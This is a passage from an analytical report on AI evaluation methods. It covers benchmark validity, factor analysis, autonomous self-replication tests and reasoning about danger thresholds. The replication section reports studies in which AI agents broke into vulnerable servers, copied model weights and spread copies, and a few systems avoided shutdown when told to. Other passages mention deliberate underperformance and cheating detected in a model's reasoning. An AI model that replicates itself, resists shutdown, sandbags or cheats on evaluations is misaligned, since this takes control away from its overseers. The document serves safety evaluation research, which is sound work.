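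Psychology has not done much better. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. An AI evaluator who uses a human test may therefore be using one whose validity is unknown even for humans.

### A general factor, and the effect of size

Researchers who have a large table of scores can look for convergent and discriminant evidence themselves. Their usual tool is *factor analysis*, which asks whether a few unobserved quantities could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. With a single factor, a model's score $x_i$ on test $i$ is

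$$x_i = \lambda_i f + e_i$$

Here $f$ is the model's level on the factor, the *loading* $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the test reflects the factor, and $e_i$ is everything specific to that test. If all quantities are on a standard scale, two tests with loadings of 0.8 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. People's scores on almost all mental tests correlate positively. Charles Spearman explained this in 1904 with a general factor, which psychologists call *g*.

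Ilić and Gignac looked for such a factor in language models in 2024. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes their study. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard of open models and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They assigned the leaderboard's tests to abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. No statistical model with these separate abilities fitted the data acceptably. The statistical model that did fit had one factor for knowledge and reading, and another that affected every test. Ilić and Gignac called this general factor "artificial general ability". It had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

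The failed fit is a reason for caution about Freiesleben's first step, because he would start from the same theory. Kearns goes further and calls it misguided to apply theories of human ability to models. Freiesleben could answer that the leaderboard's tests were not designed to separate these abilities.

A general factor can also appear without any general ability. If we gave tests of arithmetic, vocabulary and running speed to children aged 5 to 15, the scores would correlate strongly, because older children do better at all three. Model size could similarly make AI models' scores correlate. Kearns therefore analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and logic problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and model size explained 47% of the differences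 between models on this factor.

To remove the effect of size, Kearns predicted each model's score from its size and then correlated what was left over. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The standard formula for removing a third variable $z$ from the correlation between $x$ and $y$ shows why it didn't fall further:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

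If model size explains 30% of the variation in scores on each of two tasks, controlling for size reduces a correlation of 0.64 between them to (0.64 − 0.30)/0.70, or about 0.49. In Kearns's data, size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores on a task, which is enough to inflate the correlations but not to produce them.

Kearns's results support a milder claim than his conclusion that the general factor is an illusion, a stand-in for size. Size explains less than half of the differences on the factor. He also tested predictions of the top scores on each of the 19 tasks, and factors estimated from the other 18 tasks did better than size alone every time, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 3.56. If the factors only stood in for size, they should have done no better than size.

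He also argues that the dominant factor splits into three when the statistical model includes size, and that these three account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But he had also converted the scores to a logit-based scale, and that conversion alone, without size in the model, gave shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Most of the change therefore seems to come from the conversion.

What remains after the adjustment could be a general ability, the quality of the training data, or skill with multiple-choice questions, since all 19 tasks used that format. Many models on such leaderboards are versions of one another, so the 4,395 models provide less information than that many unrelated models would, just as related questions provide less than unrelated ones.

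Researchers also disagree on how many factors there are. Burnell and colleagues found three in data from 29 models, Kearns used five, and Maimon and colleagues found eight in data from 60 models. Zhu points out that the number depends as much on the rule for keeping a factor as on the data.

### Do economic benchmarks measure something of their own?

Leaderboards now include benchmarks meant to represent paid work, such as GDPval, a set of professional tasks. If these benchmarks measure a separate economic ability, buyers should look at them separately. Zhu tested whether they do, using the leaderboard that the firm Artificial Analysis published on 6 July 2026. He fixed his hypotheses and the thresholds for accepting them before the analysis. The data covered twelve benchmarks, four of them economic, and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning-effort setting. The main tests used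 the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu kept a factor only if it explained more variation than a factor from random data of the same size would. The first factor explained 9.53 times the variation of a single benchmark, compared with 1.79 for random data. The second explained 0.91 times, compared with 1.57. By this rule there is only one factor, with no separate factor for the economic benchmarks.

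Developers rarely publish the sizes of leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on the first factor. When he extracted three factors to compare their shares, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation before the adjustment and 59.6% after it. The fall of 14.9 points was just short of his threshold of 15, and he reports it as a failure. The interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so it is unclear whether the share fell at all.

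Zhu then asked whether several factors predict economic scores better than one overall index:

1. Set aside one economic benchmark.
2. Summarize the other eleven in two ways, as a simple average and as three factors.
3. Use each summary to predict the missing scores, for models that had no part in fitting the prediction.
4. Compare the errors, and repeat for the other economic benchmarks.

The simple average explained 77% of the variation in the missing scores, and three factors explained 81%. The average squared error fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055, so the improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

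The two results don't contradict each other. Zhu's rule for counting factors sets a high bar when there are only 96 configurations, and a factor that misses it can still produce a small, detectable gain in prediction. But the gain doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure an economic ability. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better, by a slightly larger margin. When Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors, so the test doesn't show whether academic benchmarks alone would have been enough. The advantage also reversed when he used prediction methods based on decision trees, although those fitted the data less well.

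A buyer learns more by comparing models released at about the same time, because a ranking of models from different years mostly reflects when they came out.

The missing factor doesn't show that there is only one ability either. Newer phones tend to have better cameras and longer battery life, so the two would correlate strongly across many phones even though they are separate features. Developers likewise improve their models at mathematics, coding and office work at the same time. Correlations between models can't distinguish one ability from several that improve together. An experiment could, for instance by training a model only on office tasks and checking whether its mathematics also improves. Borsboom's account calls for this kind of evidence, and Cronbach and Meehl also considered a retest more powerful when it followed an experimental change.

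### Predicting success from what a question demands

Factor studies depend on which models happen to be in the table, and Kearns notes that the population of models changes too fast for stable factors. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from the questions. Their *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. The method works roughly as follows:

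1. Write a rubric for each of 18 demands that a question can make, such as logical reasoning or specialist knowledge. The rubric describes what a question at each level looks like.
2. Have a language model rate every question on every rubric. The ratings form the question's demand profile.
3. Give the questions to the models under test, and record how their success falls as each demand rises. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
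4. Train a program to predict from the demand profile whether a particular model will answer a question correctly, and check it on new questions.

This method bases a question's difficulty level on its content, not on models' answers as item response theory does, so even a question that no model has solved gets a level.

Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks. The method's predictions were better than those of programs that worked directly from the question text, especially on tasks and benchmarks not used in training.

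Accurate predictions on new benchmarks are stronger evidence than accurate predictions on more questions of the same kind. They show that the ratings capture something that carries over from one test to another, but not that each scale measures the ability it is named after. The predictions could be just as good if questions that the rubric rates as demanding in reasoning also tend to be long, and models fail because of the length. To separate these explanations, a researcher could make questions longer without adding reasoning, or add reasoning without making them longer, and see which change lowers the success rate.

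### When prediction is enough

In Zhu's study, a model's release date and size alone explained 46% of the variation in the economic scores. Release date predicts the scores because developers have improved their models over time, but it doesn't measure the ability to do office work. It would fail to predict the scores of a small new model built for a single purpose.

A company that wants to know which model will fill in its tax forms correctly can check whether a benchmark score predicts that. It doesn't need to know whether the score measures reasoning, as long as the forms and the models stay similar to the ones it checked.

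Cronbach and Meehl thought that most users of tests are in a different position. A counsellor has to predict how someone will behave in situations nobody has collected data on, which requires a theory of what the test measures. One scale in a well-known personality questionnaire shows how prediction and theory can support each other. Psychologists built it from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. High scores later turned up among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors and pupils who dropped out of high school. Clinicians could have guessed these results from their idea of what the scale measured, but not from a description of the original patients alone. The more varied the successful predictions, the harder it is to find another explanation that fits them all.

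Wide-ranging prediction is therefore much stronger evidence about what a test measures than prediction within one family of questions. Claims about dangerous abilities need this stronger evidence because they concern events that are rare or have never happened. An evaluator can't check whether a benchmark predicts such an event until the event occurs. Until then, anyone who uses the benchmark to predict it is relying on a theory of what the questions measure, even if that theory is unstated.

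## Autonomous replication: from component tasks to the whole ability

Testing autonomous replication on the open internet would be dangerous, so claims about it rest on tests of separate skills or of simplified versions of the whole process. Researchers also use the term for several different abilities, which means two evaluations can lead to opposite conclusions even if their findings are consistent.

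### What counts as replication

A working copy of an AI system needs the model's *weights* (the numbers it learned in training), the harness that lets it act, and a computer powerful enough to run them. Definitions of replication differ in how many of these the system has to obtain for itself.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) sets a demanding standard, *autonomous replication and adaptation* (ARA). A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install its own weights and harness on new machines and improve itself, and recognize when a strategy has failed and try another. Kinniment and colleagues didn't require the system to steal its weights from its developer, so that the definition would still be useful if somebody had already leaked or stolen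 them.

Google DeepMind's 2024 concept of *self-proliferation* is similar. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes copying as a core part of self-proliferation, along with surviving autonomously and maintaining a network of agents. The paper defines replication much more narrowly, as a system creating a separate, running copy of itself, with the same functions, on a machine it can already access.

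Two benchmarks from 2025 add further versions. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that the UK government's AI Security Institute built to test the skills needed for replication. They cover obtaining weights and computing power, setting up a copy, and keeping it running. The benchmark in *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) is the least demanding, since an agent can pass by copying its own program code without any weights.

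| Definition | Money | Computing power | Own weights | Staying in operation | Resisting shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARA | Must earn it | Must obtain it | Must install them, but needn't steal them | Must change a failing strategy | Not listed |
| Self-proliferation | Implied by surviving alone | Implied by surviving alone | Must create copies of itself | Must survive autonomously | Implied at most |
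| RepliBench | Tested | Tested | Must obtain them | Tested | Not a separate area |
| Pan and colleagues' local copying | Not needed | Supplied | Must copy and start them | Copy must run without the original | Separate experiment |
| SOCK | Not needed | Supplied | Not needed | Tested | Not needed |

The same model can meet one definition of replication but not another. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all five SOCK tasks, including copying its code to a neighbouring container (a software environment that behaves like a separate computer). But its weights stayed on Google's servers, so it hadn't replicated under Pan and colleagues' definition. If Google switched off the model, the copy would stop working. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) would also exclude this case, because its definition requires copying the weights, the code and the software environment.

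The definitions can't be ranked from loosest to strictest either. An open model, whose weights anyone can download, may meet Pan and colleagues' definition but not the ARA definition, because it can't earn money. A closed model might meet the ARA definition if someone gave it its weights, but still fail the part of RepliBench that tests whether it can obtain them.

In its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute describes self-replication as a model copying itself without an explicit prompt. But in its tests the institute tells the model what to do, so the results show only whether a model can replicate, not whether it would try to unprompted. The institute has seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

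### What the first component tests could rule out

Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on an early Claude model, on twelve tasks. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to retraining a small language model to handle longer texts. All were meant to be easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), so an agent capable of ARA should have passed most or all of them.

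The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but couldn't recover when something went wrong. In one task, an agent took more than a hundred actions trying to trick a consenting student into revealing login details, but it researched a different person with the same name.

Each agent had only one run per task, and a single failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%, by the method used earlier for runs of failures. So the case for inability rested on four agents failing at several different tasks, for reasons the researchers could see. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA, but that the tests couldn't rule it out for the next generation of models, or for better agents built from the same models.

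These tests are better at ruling out an ability than at establishing it. If a task is necessary for replication, a model that can't do it can't replicate. But a model that passes all twelve tasks might still fail at something the suite left out, or fail when it has to do everything in sequence.

### From under 5% to over 60%

RepliBench scores have since risen quickly. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on the same 11. The best models did well at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but did worse at setting up a copy and keeping access to the machine.

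The 60% is an average over separate tasks, not the chance that a model would replicate. The UK AI Security Institute considered the models of 2025 unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate.

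*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites another RepliBench result, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. This score is more generous because it counts a success if any of ten attempts works. A model that succeeds in 6.7% of independent attempts has a 50% chance of at least one success in ten, so the result is compatible with a low success rate per attempt.

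SOCK reports a similar score on much easier tasks. Raizada and colleagues tested eight models on five tasks, and the models completed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations, or 65%. In the easiest task, an agent must copy its code into the folder it is already working in. In others, it must keep a process running in the background or restart one on a schedule. SOCK's scales for replication and persistence run from 0 to 5, but the tasks stop at level 2 on both. Three models passed all five tasks, so the test can't show how much further they could go. It also leaves out buying computing power, which Raizada and colleagues consider central to the higher levels.

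SOCK's overall score doesn't rank the models by what they can do, because it also depends on speed, resource use and the number of detectable events, and one very low task result can drag down the total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed five, but both scored 52.76. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed five and scored 7.58. The number of tasks passed is a better measure of ability, although it appears to rest on a single run of each task.

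### How often all the parts succeed together

Suppose replication requires four tasks, and a model succeeds at each 60% of the time. The chance that it succeeds at all four in the same run could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

For example, four components might each fail in four of ten runs. If they all fail in the same four runs, the other six runs succeed. But if the first fails in runs 1 to 4, the second in runs 5 to 8, and the third in runs 9 and 10 and two others, every run contains a failure. Each component has a 60% success rate in both cases.

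In general, if $k$ components succeed with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_k$,

$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i-(k-1)\right)\ \le\ P(\text{all succeed})\ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

The upper limit holds because a model can't complete all the components more often than it completes the hardest one. The lower limit comes from spreading the failures over as many runs as possible. If the model completes each of the four components in 90% of runs, it fails each in 10%, so at most 40% of runs include a failure and at least 60% succeed.

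| Success rate of each of four components | Lowest joint rate | Joint rate if independent | Highest joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 13% | 60% |
| 75% | 0% | 32% | 75% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| 95% | 80% | 81% | 95% |
| 99% | 96% | 96% | 99% |

Component scores therefore narrow the possible success rates for the whole task a lot when they are high, but very little when they are middling. An evaluator who multiplies four 60% rates and reports 13% has assumed that the components are independent. More runs of the separate tests wouldn't narrow the range, because it already treats the component rates as exact. If each rate came from only ten runs, the range would be wider, because six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 31% to 83%.

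Dependence between the components could raise or lower the joint rate. A shared cause of failure, like the misused tool in the earlier example, raises it above 13%. Components can also compete for a limited resource, which lowers the joint rate. For example, an agent that uses much of its memory on the early steps has less left for the later ones.

Like the milestone method, the formula assumes that the agent succeeds at each component as often in a complete run as in a separate test. If a step is harder when it starts from the agent's own messy work than from a prepared situation, the true joint rate can fall below the lower limit calculated from the separate tests.

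### Tests of the whole process

Scoring the components in the same runs removes the problem of unknown dependence between them. Air and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research did this in 2026 with agents that had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its harness onto it, and start the copy so that it answered questions. The table shows the share of runs that reached each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

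| Model | Full control of the server | Weights copied | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

A model can do well at almost every step of a task and still rarely complete it. Air and colleagues split the replication task they gave Qwen3.5-122B into nine steps. The model passed each step in an average of 85% of the runs that reached it, but it produced a working copy in only 9 of 47 runs. Many of the failures seem to have come from the harness. When runs failed after the agent had handed the copying to a second agent, the usual causes were an overfull memory or a time limit, which a better harness might avoid.

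Scores for the separate stages also show progress that the final result doesn't show. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the rate of copying the weights rose from 22% to 86%, while the rate of working copies rose only from 6% to 16%, an increase that could be due to chance. Three months later, the rate of working copies reached 81% with Opus 4.6. As with the floor effects described earlier, progress appeared in the easier stage first. This is a good reason to keep component scores even when a test covers the whole process.

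Refusals leave the success rates uncertain, as the disputed runs did in the earlier example. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so if it had always tried, its success rate could have been from 7% to 69%. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and produced a working copy in 12 of the other 36, which gives a range of 15% to 71%.

Only the Qwen models copied themselves in Pan and colleagues' sense. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's instead. This shows that they could set up a working model on a server they had broken into, which is an important part of replication.

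Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others on three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes after a single prompt. In the more controlled tests of Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third, though the targets differed. At 6%, a copy would need about 16 attempts on average to produce one more. A population of copies grows only if each makes more than one successor before somebody removes it, so we can't tell from the success rate of a single attempt whether a model could spread.

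Separate work at Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), also found that models with up to 30 billion parameters can complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they combine them. GLM-5.2, which is larger, and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match these models on the simplified tests by the end of 2026.

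### What the tests leave out

Even exact success rates would leave two other gaps. The first is that a suite may omit a necessary component. Suppose the four tested components each succeed 90% of the time, so the rate at which all four succeed together is between 60% and 90%. If replication also needs a fifth, untested component, the success rate for the whole could be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable machines with suitable processors is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, but they told the agent in its prompt which server to attack. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the target machine was already within reach. Neither study required the system to earn money or stay hidden for long.

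A suite can also include components that turn out to be unnecessary, and then its scores don't set even an upper limit on the ability to replicate. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent worked out that the weights were publicly available and downloaded them instead of copying them from the original machine. A test of whether a model can steal its weights from a secure server therefore matters only for a closed model, since an open one doesn't need to pass it to replicate.

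The other gap is between simulated settings and real ones. Palisade's servers each had one easily exploited weakness and no defences such as intrusion detection, and they stored login details where real web applications rarely do. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, who compared such environments to "soft jelly". He thinks the results might look far less alarming in a company network with even moderate monitoring, partly because moving about 100 gigabytes for every copy would attract attention.

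His point about size will weaken as smaller models improve. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware, though that is only one component of replication. The objection about missing defences will last longer. But Palisade didn't tune its harnesses or train any model for the task, and either might have raised the success rates. A laboratory result can therefore overstate or understate what models can do in the real world, and it doesn't show by how much.

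### Has a red line been passed?

In 2024 Pan and three co-authors published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. Their larger 2025 study tested 32 open models ten times each and found that 11 could replicate themselves. The argument that AI systems have crossed this line needs four premises.

1. *Replication without human help is a red line.* Pan and colleagues cite international statements on AI safety and the frameworks of leading developers. The support from developers has weakened. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped replication from the capabilities that trigger its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer lets it decide whether a model can be released. Neither change shows that the international statements were wrong to draw the line.

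2. *Eleven systems replicated themselves without human help.* The experiments support this well, on Pan and colleagues' definition. The researchers told each system to replicate but gave it no procedure, and they counted a trial as a success only if the copy was running and responded. The rates are less certain than the fact that copying happened. A model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in one trial out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate of 2% to 40%. The 21 models that never succeeded could each have a rate of up to 26%, so eleven is a minimum.

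3. *The results contradict the reassuring ones from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.* Pan and colleagues say that they followed the same protocol as the companies and that their task covers the same skills. But the companies tested different models on separate sub-tasks, and covering the same skills doesn't make two tests equally hard. Pan and colleagues also point out that their models rank well below the companies' models on public leaderboards. This makes it plausible that the stronger models could do the same work if they had access to their weights, which they normally don't.

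4. *What the systems did is what the line forbids.* If the line says that no AI system should be able to copy itself without human help, these systems crossed it. If it marks the point at which people can no longer shut a system down, they didn't, because the original and the copy both ran in containers on the researchers' own equipment.

The dispute is mostly about the last premise. The researchers supplied the target machine, the network connection and local access to the weights, which are among the hardest things for a runaway system to obtain. Pan and colleagues partly answer this with further experiments, in which some systems copied themselves onto machines with missing software and little disk space, or were told to avoid a shutdown and did. These results show more adaptability than the basic task does, but the systems still didn't have to acquire a machine.

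Their case for testing the whole process is stronger than their claim about the line. In a component test, an agent might install an open model, but that model can't go on to replicate, whereas a complete copy of the system might. Only a complete run shows whether an agent can plan the sequence, notice what is missing and recover from its own mistakes. Palisade's results support this case, since several models did well at most stages but poorly at the whole process. But even a test of the whole process can leave out the step of obtaining a machine if someone provides one beforehand.

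Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, compared Pan and colleagues' study with the RepliBench paper. They judged that both studies reasonably measured what they were meant to measure, but advised caution about how much of the ability each covered and how well the results would apply in real conditions. They counted Pan and colleagues' study as evidence for autonomous replication and RepliBench as evidence against it, and under their rules this conflict makes the overall evidence "speculative".

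Much of this conflict comes from using one name for two abilities. A model can copy itself onto a machine it can access and still lack some of the skills it would need to survive on its own, so both results can be right. Uuk and colleagues call the studies complementary. If they had assessed local copying and independent survival separately, the evidence would have looked fairly good for copying and weak for survival. Their assessment also covers only studies they found by August 2025, so it leaves out Palisade's results.

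### What would settle it

More trials in any of these set-ups would only make their success rates more precise. To show that a model has the whole ability, evaluators would need a closed but realistic network in which nobody gives the agent a target machine, money or working login details, and in which defenders try to find and remove the copies. The test would need to last long enough to count how many further copies each copy makes before it disappears. If that number stayed above one against competent defenders, the objection that the test environments are too easy would be much weaker.

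To show that a model can't replicate autonomously, evaluators would need to identify a step that replication requires and show that agents repeatedly fail at it, even with good tools and training. They would also have to look for ways around that step, since agents in several of these experiments found routes that nobody had planned.

Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers can ever make tests of the most dangerous abilities fully realistic, because more realistic tests are harder to contain. A real incident would provide that realism, but they warn that in the most severe cases people might not detect the incident, trace it to a particular system, or recover from it.

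## Claims that a danger threshold has or has not been crossed

A developer that sets a capability threshold has to decide whether each new model has crossed it. If a model breaks into a well-defended network once, without help or leaked answers, we know it can do so in that setting. Even if it fails a hundred times, it might have succeeded with a better prompt, a better harness or more time.

### Why success tells us more than failure

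Philosophers have long argued about what it means for a person to be able to do something. Harding and Sharadin (2024) draw on that debate in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* to analyse claims about language models. They propose a *conditional analysis*, on which a model has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that models are agents.

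A model that completes a task must have tried and been able to do it. If it fails, it may lack the capability, or it may have refused the task, misunderstood it or stopped early. Models can also underperform on purpose, so evaluators have to consider that possibility.

A model can also fail because of the test conditions. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. They count everything else as background conditions, including the rule for picking the next token, the company's hidden instructions, any tools, and even the software that splits text into tokens. Changing that software can sometimes improve a model's performance.

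An evaluator still has to check that a success is genuine by ruling out leaked answers, lenient grading and hints that gave the solution away. A single success also doesn't show that the model succeeds reliably, as Harding and Sharadin's definition requires.

Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do by using it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that can't create it alone. Many thresholds concern misuse by people, and a test of the model working alone could miss that danger.

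Having many possible routes to a harm makes it even harder to show that a model can't cause it. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a post by a company that tests AI models, points out that an attacker can usually carry out a given threat through several combinations of capabilities. A model poses the risk if it has every capability in one combination. To show that a model doesn't pose the risk, the evaluator has to show that it lacks at least one capability from each combination.

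### The best case for inability

It would be a mistake to conclude that failures prove nothing. In 2024, researchers began to write templates for *safety cases*, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe as structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe in a given context. One early template, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, listed a model's inability to cause a catastrophe as the first of four ways to argue for safety. Arthur Goemans and colleagues then worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. Such an argument runs roughly as follows:

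1. Identify the ways in which the model could cause the harm.
2. For each one, find a task that the model would have to be able to do, and make a test version that is no harder than the real thing.
3. Test the model with at least as much skill, time and money as a realistic attacker would have.
4. Show that it fails by a wide margin.

Someone can always object that nobody has tried the perfect prompt. The answer is that a failed search is evidence of absence to the extent that the search would have found what it was looking for. Let $p$ be the probability, before testing, that the model has the capability, and let $s$ be the probability that the tests would reveal it if it did. If the tests reveal nothing, the probability becomes

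$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

Suppose the probability that a model has a dangerous capability is 50% before testing, and let $s$ be the chance that the tests would reveal the capability if the model had it. If the model fails the tests, the probability falls to 33% when $s$ is 50%, to 9% when $s$ is 90%, and to 1% when $s$ is 99%. A claim that the model lacks the capability is therefore only as strong as the case that $s$ is high, and a thousand more runs in a harness that doesn't work won't raise $s$.

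Several kinds of evidence can strengthen a claim that a model has not crossed a danger threshold. If a stronger model or a human passes the same task in the same harness, the set-up works. If the evaluators fine-tune the model to stop it refusing, refusal no longer explains a failure. They can also give the model part of the solution and see whether it can finish, or ask a second team to try independently. If the success rate stops rising as they put in more effort, further effort is less likely to change the result.

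A wide margin also makes it easier to show that a model is below a danger threshold. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of runs, and no known improvement in elicitation has multiplied the odds of success on such tasks by more than ten. A tenfold increase in the odds would raise the model's success rate to about 9%. This is still far below a threshold of 50%, so the evaluators don't have to show that their elicitation was perfect.

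When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it combined test results with other evidence that outsiders could not have learned from the scores alone. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of the model's reasoning that detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a new "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading.

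The argument has since become harder to make, because an inability claim depends on tests the model still fails, and developers are running out of them. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence in its August assessment of research automation partly because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report didn't adequately support this claim, but did not find that the risk was high.

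Another weakness of long safety cases is that small doubts add up. Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every subclaim. If a case needs ten subclaims and each is 95% certain, the chance that all ten are true could be as low as 50%.

### Below, above or undecided

If a result is an interval, the evaluator can compare it with a limit by a simple rule:

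- If the whole interval is below the limit, the evidence supports "not crossed".
- If the whole interval is above the limit, the evidence supports "crossed".
- If the limit is inside the interval, the evidence leaves the question undecided.

People often report that a model is below a danger threshold because nobody has shown that it is above, overlooking the possibility that the evidence doesn't settle the question. A model's best result so far is only a lower bound on its ability, so it can't show that the threshold has not been crossed. To show that, the evaluator needs an upper bound, which has to come from the kind of argument used to show that a model lacks an ability.

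The limit also needs a definition. Irregular suggests plotting a model's success rate against task difficulty and choosing a success rate in advance, such as 10%. The model's capability level is then the difficulty at which the curve crosses that rate. This method is clear and easy to repeat, but the result depends heavily on the chosen rate. On METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering the rate from 80% to 20% raises the capability level to tasks more than a hundred times as long. A low rate makes sense when an attacker can retry unnoticed, but a high one makes more sense if the first failure would raise the alarm.

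### Guard bands

A developer still has to act when a result is inconclusive. Engineers face the same problem when a part measures close to its maximum permitted size. Their standard guide, JCGM 106:2012 from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (the science of measurement), distinguishes two limits. The true value must stay within the *tolerance limit*, and the inspector compares the measured value with the *acceptance limit*. The gap between them is called a *guard band*.

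Suppose a shaft must be no thicker than 10.00 mm, and the gauge has a standard error of 0.01 mm. An inspector who accepts every shaft that measures 10.00 mm or less will pass some that are too thick. If the cutoff is lowered to 9.98 mm, a shaft that measures exactly 9.98 mm has only about a 2% chance of being too thick, but the factory will scrap more good shafts. Traffic police often put the guard band on the other side of the limit, fining only drivers whose measured speed is well above it, because they would rather miss some speeders than punish someone who obeyed the law.

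The position of the decision limit should therefore depend on which mistake costs more. Let $C_M$ be the cost of missing a real crossing and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. If the probability of a crossing is $p$, treating the model as having crossed has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with standard error $u$, this condition fixes how far the decision limit moves from the threshold $L$.

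| Cost of a missed crossing ÷ cost of a false alarm | Treat as crossed if the probability exceeds | Decision limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 90% | $L + 1.28u$ |
| 1 | 50% | $L$ |
| 4 | 20% | $L - 0.84u$ |
| 9 | 10% | $L - 1.28u$ |
| 99 | 1% | $L - 2.33u$ |

AI evaluators can borrow the idea of a guard band more easily than the numbers used to set one. A laboratory can find a gauge's error by checking it against a known length, but nobody has a model of known ability for checking an evaluation harness. Guard bands of this kind also allow only for errors that could go in either direction, while weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. A developer who suspects weak elicitation should correct the estimate before applying the guard band, or widen the band.

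### Anthropic and two years of progress in one

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, paraphrases it as the point where AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

Anthropic told the public only that the acceleration was below two, but the private version of the same report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration could plausibly be above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from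 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By the rule above, Anthropic's result was undecided.

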